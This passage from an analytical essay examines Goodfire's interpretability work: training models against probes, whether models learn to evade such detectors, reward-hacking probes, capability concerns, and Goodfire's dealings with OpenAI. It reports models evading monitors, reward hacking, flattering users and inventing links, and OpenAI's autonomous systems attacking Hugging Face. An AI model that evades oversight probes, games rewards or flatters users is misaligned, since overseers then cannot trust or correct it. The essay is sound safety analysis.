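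The headline figure describes a model with a monitor attached, and training alone accounts for 10 points. When the researchers gave the untrained Gemma the same monitor and inserted its corrections into the text, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

The results on side effects are more encouraging. The trained model made nearly as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

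The experiment also gives some evidence that Gemma learned the task rather than a way to evade the reward probes. Its corrections and retractions improved during training, according to Gemini's grades. The probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, although the researchers checked this in only one training run. Gemini had supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistake in its judgments could have affected both the training and the evaluation. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

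Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but say more training could change that. Factual accuracy is also a favourable test, because a second model can check the claims against the web, while nobody has a comparable reference for checking a model's hidden motives.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) studied the same problem in models of about a billion parameters. It found that probes remained better at detecting toxicity when the models were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than when they were trained on example answers. When the original probe did weaken, a newly trained one could detect toxicity again, so the information was still in the model. But toxicity is easy to see in a model's output, and the study doesn't show that training new probes would also work for deception.

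### The parts nobody has interpreted

Selecting parts of the gradient, as in the pirate example, differs from penalising a detector's score. Critics of McGrath's essay replied that the difference helps only if researchers can identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, they argued, the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour moves into the parts researchers don't understand. Simple deletion fails in this way, because pirate speech returns through directions that nobody blocked. Tests in which SAEs missed most of the known features in artificial activations also support the objection.

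Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had commented on a draft of McGrath's essay, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. An intervention has to be extremely robust if evading it is the only way for the model to do well. But if the model can also do well by learning what the developer wants, evading the intervention only has to be harder than learning that. His argument implies that researchers may not need to understand every part of the model. Nanda says his own work on removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning gives the argument some support.

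In the pirate example, deletion leaves the model no acceptable way to predict pirate words, so it has to work around the deletion. In the hallucination experiment, Gemma could get its reward by making good corrections. Nanda's argument explains both results, but it is less reassuring when the desired behaviour is hard to learn and easy to imitate convincingly.

Nanda also questions why developers may train on a model's behaviour but never on its internals, since both are imperfect measures of what they want. Internals might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it had detected a test. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be the independent check that critics want to protect, saying "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." He worries more about developers repeatedly retraining a probe during a model's training, because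 the model could then become hard for any probe to read.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. If a model's behaviour looks suspicious, a developer can check its written reasoning and then its internals, but after training on the internals there may be nothing further to check. The commenter also expected AI companies to use any helpful method until somebody proved that it hid bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that there are many possible ways to check internals, and that an activation oracle might still work after a simple probe had failed. He agreed that finding out how dangerous the technique is should be a high priority. He thought frontier labs were unlikely to adopt it soon because changing their training systems would be so much trouble. Another commenter estimated that the changes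 would take a few days.

### Correcting the training data

Goodfire's later work on training data avoids part of this dispute because it can be applied before a model has learned anything. Ho had told Sequoia Capital that he wanted to know how every piece of training data affects a model. *Predictive Data Debugging* and its accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), attempt this for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of the experiments used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 published with its Olmo 3 models.

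The method runs both answers in each pair through a model that has not yet been trained on them and measures how much more strongly each feature activates on the preferred answer than on the rejected one. A large positive difference predicts that training will encourage whatever the feature represents. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned (an R² of 0.9).

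Preference training on Dolci improved the models' general abilities but made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. With targeted changes to the data or the training, the models' abilities improved by a similar amount without the loss of safety. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found that safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model weakened during preference training. These findings matter for misuse because ordinary training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

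The method also revealed changes that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of pairs encouraged stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. As Ai2 pointed out, Goodfire found this without first defining it as a behaviour to monitor. This is better evidence for Ho's case against black-box testing than several of his own examples. The researchers also planted references to goblins in the data, which made the model mention goblins in about half its responses. They then used the method to find the cause and remove the effect.

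Training had taught one model to offer web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and Goodfire could only partly reduce these. It also couldn't fully stop a model from flattering users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested variants of Goodfire's method on a different stage of Olmo's training, removing the examples most likely to cause a behaviour and then training again. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained on only a narrow subset of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception, which is consistent with Goodfire's better results on refusal.

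Removing bad examples puts less pressure on a model to evade a detector, because the model isn't rewarded for a low score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning its training reward by cheating. The researchers suggest using the probes to pause a training run or to find faulty tasks that invite cheating, and neither use rewards the model for evading detection. But they are also studying how to stop models from learning to cheat in the first place, and are considering methods that could bring this pressure back. Nanda had said that training on internals to prevent reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

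## Whether selling interpretability speeds up AI and distorts the company's incentives

A tool that shows developers what a model learns from each piece of data can also help them get more out of that data. The capability objection is that anything that makes models cheaper to train or more reliable also helps companies build more powerful models sooner. Someone could accept that Goodfire's methods work and leave safety checks intact, and still think the world would be safer if nobody sold those methods.

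### Learning more from fewer examples

Goodfire's own plans make the objection much stronger. In his essay for Goodfire on intentional design, McGrath says the approach will make a model's training process easier to align and will also allow "sample-efficient learning", which means learning from fewer examples. He expects the same techniques to produce both benefits.

McGrath argues that a model learns little from each judgement of its work. In preference training, each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and training applies it to every difference between them, including tone and length. An expert who writes "the method is right but the third step is missing" gives far more information, but ordinary training discards most of it. McGrath wants to use feature labels to apply such a comment only to the relevant parts of the model. A second reason developers would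 need less data is that they could choose not to teach accidental patterns, instead of using large and varied datasets to drown them out. He compares the change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering and expects a "dramatically better return to scale".

If the method halved the number of expert judgements needed to teach a model a skill, a developer could teach twice as many skills on the same budget. Competition would push the developer to do so, whatever Goodfire intended.

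Ho has made similar promises. In his 2025 essay for Goodfire, he listed efficiency among the things interpretability would improve and wrote of "unlocking the full potential of artificial intelligence". He suggested to Sequoia Capital that developers might select training data that surprises the model, because such data can change it most. His comparison with the steam engine also suggests that interpretability would make AI more capable, since thermodynamics made engines more powerful as well as safer.

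Goodfire's results have been much more modest. Its hallucination experiment made a model more accurate but not more capable overall, and stopping a model's reasoning early makes it cheaper to run but no more capable. Goodfire has probably not sped up AI much so far. The objection is mainly about what happens if McGrath's plan succeeds, and because Goodfire is promising large gains, it can't easily reply that they would be small.

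### The race argument

Ho comes closest to answering the capability objection with an idea he takes from Amodei, that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", though he didn't present it as a reply. He told Sequoia Capital that people need to understand AI models before they have what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and his essay notes that leaders in the field think human-level AI could arrive within a few years. If powerful models are coming whether or not Goodfire exists, the best thing a small company can do is help people learn to understand models before then.

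The race argument can hold even if interpretability tools speed up AI somewhat. If a tool brings a thorough understanding of models forward by three years and dangerous models forward by one, it gains two years, but it loses two if those numbers are reversed. Ho doesn't estimate either number, so the race argument explains why interpretability is urgent but doesn't show that a given product helps.

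McGrath's version has a similar gap. His essay borrows Amodei's picture of AI as a bus that the passengers can steer but can't slow down, and adds that they are steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror with a badly connected wheel. The picture treats steering and speed as separate, but finer control over what a model learns could also make it learn faster. The race argument therefore works better for auditing than for intentional design, which appeals partly because it is efficient. Auditing, such as comparing two versions of a model, adds more to people's understanding than to the model's abilities.

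Many people who work on AI safety fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, which then do the same. McGrath wrote that he doesn't want to build superintelligence this way and that Goodfire isn't trying to. On LessWrong he made this a commitment on the company's behalf and said he was surprised that he had to. He calls the company's aim "scientific abundance", which requires tools for understanding specialised models that already outperform people, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, but not a general superintelligence.

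The commitment covers what Goodfire builds. It doesn't cover what Goodfire's customers build, and that became the main subject of the LessWrong discussion.

### "Terrible customers"

The discussion started in February 2026 when someone asked whether Goodfire's new $150 million in funding was a big deal. One critic called it a mildly big deal, mostly for a bad reason: the risk that training against interpretability tools would spoil them. McGrath replied by giving his conditions for using such methods in a frontier training run and citing the commitment on self-improving superintelligence.

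The critic thanked him but couldn't see how Goodfire could keep that commitment and still serve the leading AI companies, which had openly said they meant to build such a system within two or three years. The critic had assumed these companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. The concern has since become more immediate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes alarm over a recent outside assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development.

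The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, and that some were secret. Because of this and Goodfire's commercial focus, the critic doubted that the company would respond well to evidence that its methods were dangerous. The critic thought that the research was worth doing but that Goodfire was not the best organisation to do it.

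McGrath answered that frontier labs were "highly unlikely" to be among Goodfire's primary customers because they were commercially "terrible customers". There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. At that price, a lab would have good reason to develop the technology itself, especially as it is close to what the lab already does. McGrath also expected the best methods to require major changes to a lab's training systems. To help with those changes, Goodfire would almost certainly have to reveal how its methods worked, and the lab would then no longer need Goodfire.

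The critic accepted the point about trade secrets but doubted that the changes had to be so large. A lab could apply a probe during post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and use the probe's output as a reward. Goodfire's hallucination experiment did much the same thing, which supports the critic. A participant in a related LessWrong discussion observed that a common type of reward model (a model that scores answers during training) is already close to a linear probe on a network's last layer.

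McGrath also explained why he wouldn't promise never to sell to frontier labs. Goodfire might want to sell them tools that monitor a model while it runs, which he considered "almost certainly benign". It might develop a safe way of using interpretability in training, which would be "worthless unless actually deployed when it counts", although he admitted he hadn't worked out how that would happen. It might also want to sell techniques that improved alignment while bringing "a small but bounded capabilities uplift", such as ways to reduce hallucinations or control what a model learns from preference training.

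McGrath accepts part of the capability objection in the last of these exceptions. He is willing to make models somewhat more capable in return for better alignment, but he doesn't say how much is too much or who would decide. The argument about deployment is harder to fault. If frontier models are the most dangerous, a safety method that frontier labs never use can't do much good. Goodfire can't make those labs' models safer without working with them, so a blanket promise would have satisfied the critic but defeated much of the company's purpose.

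McGrath said less about the non-disparagement agreements. He called the criticism "fair", declined to go into details and said the agreements were no longer in the company's default paperwork. He recognised that this was a barrier to trust and hoped Goodfire would show through its future actions that it could be trusted. His wording implies that the agreements were once standard. It leaves open whether people who had already signed were released from them, and whether Goodfire might still ask for them in particular cases.

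### Where the profits would come from

The critic called McGrath's answer good news but predicted that a frontier lab would eventually get Goodfire's technology by buying the company, after first being a customer or partner. An acquisition would remove most of the obstacles McGrath had listed, because the lab would have exclusive use of Goodfire's methods and would not need to negotiate over trade secrets.

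The critic made this prediction because Goodfire's investors must expect large profits and, in the critic's view, "frontier model training is really where all the money is at". Several people who knew or had worked with Goodfire had told the critic that training with interpretability tools was crucial to its sales pitches. McGrath disagreed, confirming another commenter's impression that such training was one of several directions and not crucial to profitability.

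The critic asked Nanda the same question, and he said he was somewhat confused about it too. He thought that reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative, and that a commercially valuable use of interpretability would be easiest to sell to companies that train their own models or adapt open ones. He also thought investors might be making a speculative bet without much of a business plan. He said many of them had been impressed by Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened one feature in Claude and the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

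Goodfire's later business, with Silico and the Alzheimer's biomarkers, looks much like the one Nanda described. But according to Balsam, Silico subscriptions bring in little, and even a few dozen research contracts in the low seven figures would do little to justify a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors were presumably paying for something that didn't exist yet, and the critic's guess about it was reasonable.

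### OpenAI's approach

On 16 November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, according to the report, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In a newsletter the same day, The Information wrote that the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

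The best available explanation of why no sale followed is second-hand. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the report as saying that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money later, and Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives.

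The refusal is still evidence about Goodfire's incentives. At that price, investors who bought shares in February could have roughly quadrupled their money in less than a year. A company whose main plan was to sell itself to a frontier lab would have found such an offer hard to turn down, unless it expected a better one. The critic was right that frontier labs were interested, but has so far been wrong about the outcome.

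### Inside OpenAI as an assessor

On the day of The Information's report, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would work inside the company anyway. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations whose staff will examine the company's models and safeguards: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

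Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

The other assessors' jobs look more like inspections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Apollo has said it will publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception, with conclusions for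 both the public and the company. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run.

Goodfire's assignment, by contrast, seemed to Mowshowitz "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The comparison is fair whether or not OpenAI pays a fee, because OpenAI's researchers are the main users of the results. A fee would strengthen the comparison by giving Goodfire a direct financial reason to keep OpenAI satisfied. Mowshowitz was still glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. Contract work makes the findings less useful to outsiders who want to know whether the models are safe, but not to the people fixing the models.

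How much outsiders learn depends heavily on what the assessors may publish. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how restrictions had limited its work, and it says OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's promise to share "learnings and findings" is less specific than Apollo's promise of two reports on named questions, and it would be easier to satisfy with results that flatter both Goodfire and OpenAI.

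Other critics objected to the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes. Von Arx said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, which helps evaluators find their blind spots, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. These restrictions probably matter less to Goodfire than to Apollo, because a model's activations don't depend on what employees are willing to say. But Goodfire may need to know why OpenAI trained a model a certain way before it can tell a fault from a deliberate choice.

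### How independent Goodfire is

The work at OpenAI doesn't break any promise McGrath made in February, since he had refused to rule out frontier labs and had named monitoring as something Goodfire might sell them. His example, though, was tools that watch a model in use, whereas OpenAI wants help monitoring and debugging training runs, and its researchers will act on what Goodfire finds. That brings Goodfire close to frontier training, where McGrath had set his strictest condition. But the job as OpenAI describes it is to find faults in training runs, and doesn't include rewarding a model for satisfying a probe. The capability objection applies more directly, because a company that finds faults in its training runs sooner will waste less time and computing power on them.

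Ho argued for keeping Goodfire independent in July 2025, when Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked him why it shouldn't be part of a frontier lab. He said a lab's interpretability team usually studies the lab's own models, while Goodfire could compare models with different designs, and models of language, images, video and genomes, and combine what it learned. He also called a third-party perspective "deeply necessary".

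Ho's argument about breadth has held up well. Goodfire has worked with Arc Institute, Prima Mente and Ai2. In line with his argument, it declined a sale to OpenAI that would have put that range of partners at risk.

To offer a third-party perspective, Goodfire needs a variety of partners and the freedom to publish findings that a powerful partner dislikes. Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, which Ho told Sequoia Capital he believed was Anthropic's first investment ever. He attributed it to a shared belief that interpretability is critical. The stake doesn't show that Anthropic influences Goodfire's research, but Goodfire is now examining the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and has reasons to please both companies. Anthropic is a shareholder, and OpenAI controls Goodfire's access to its models and recently considered paying billions for Goodfire.

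Goodfire's past use of non-disparagement agreements makes this harder for outsiders to judge. If Goodfire softened a finding to protect a relationship, its researchers would be the first to know, but any still bound by those agreements couldn't freely say so.
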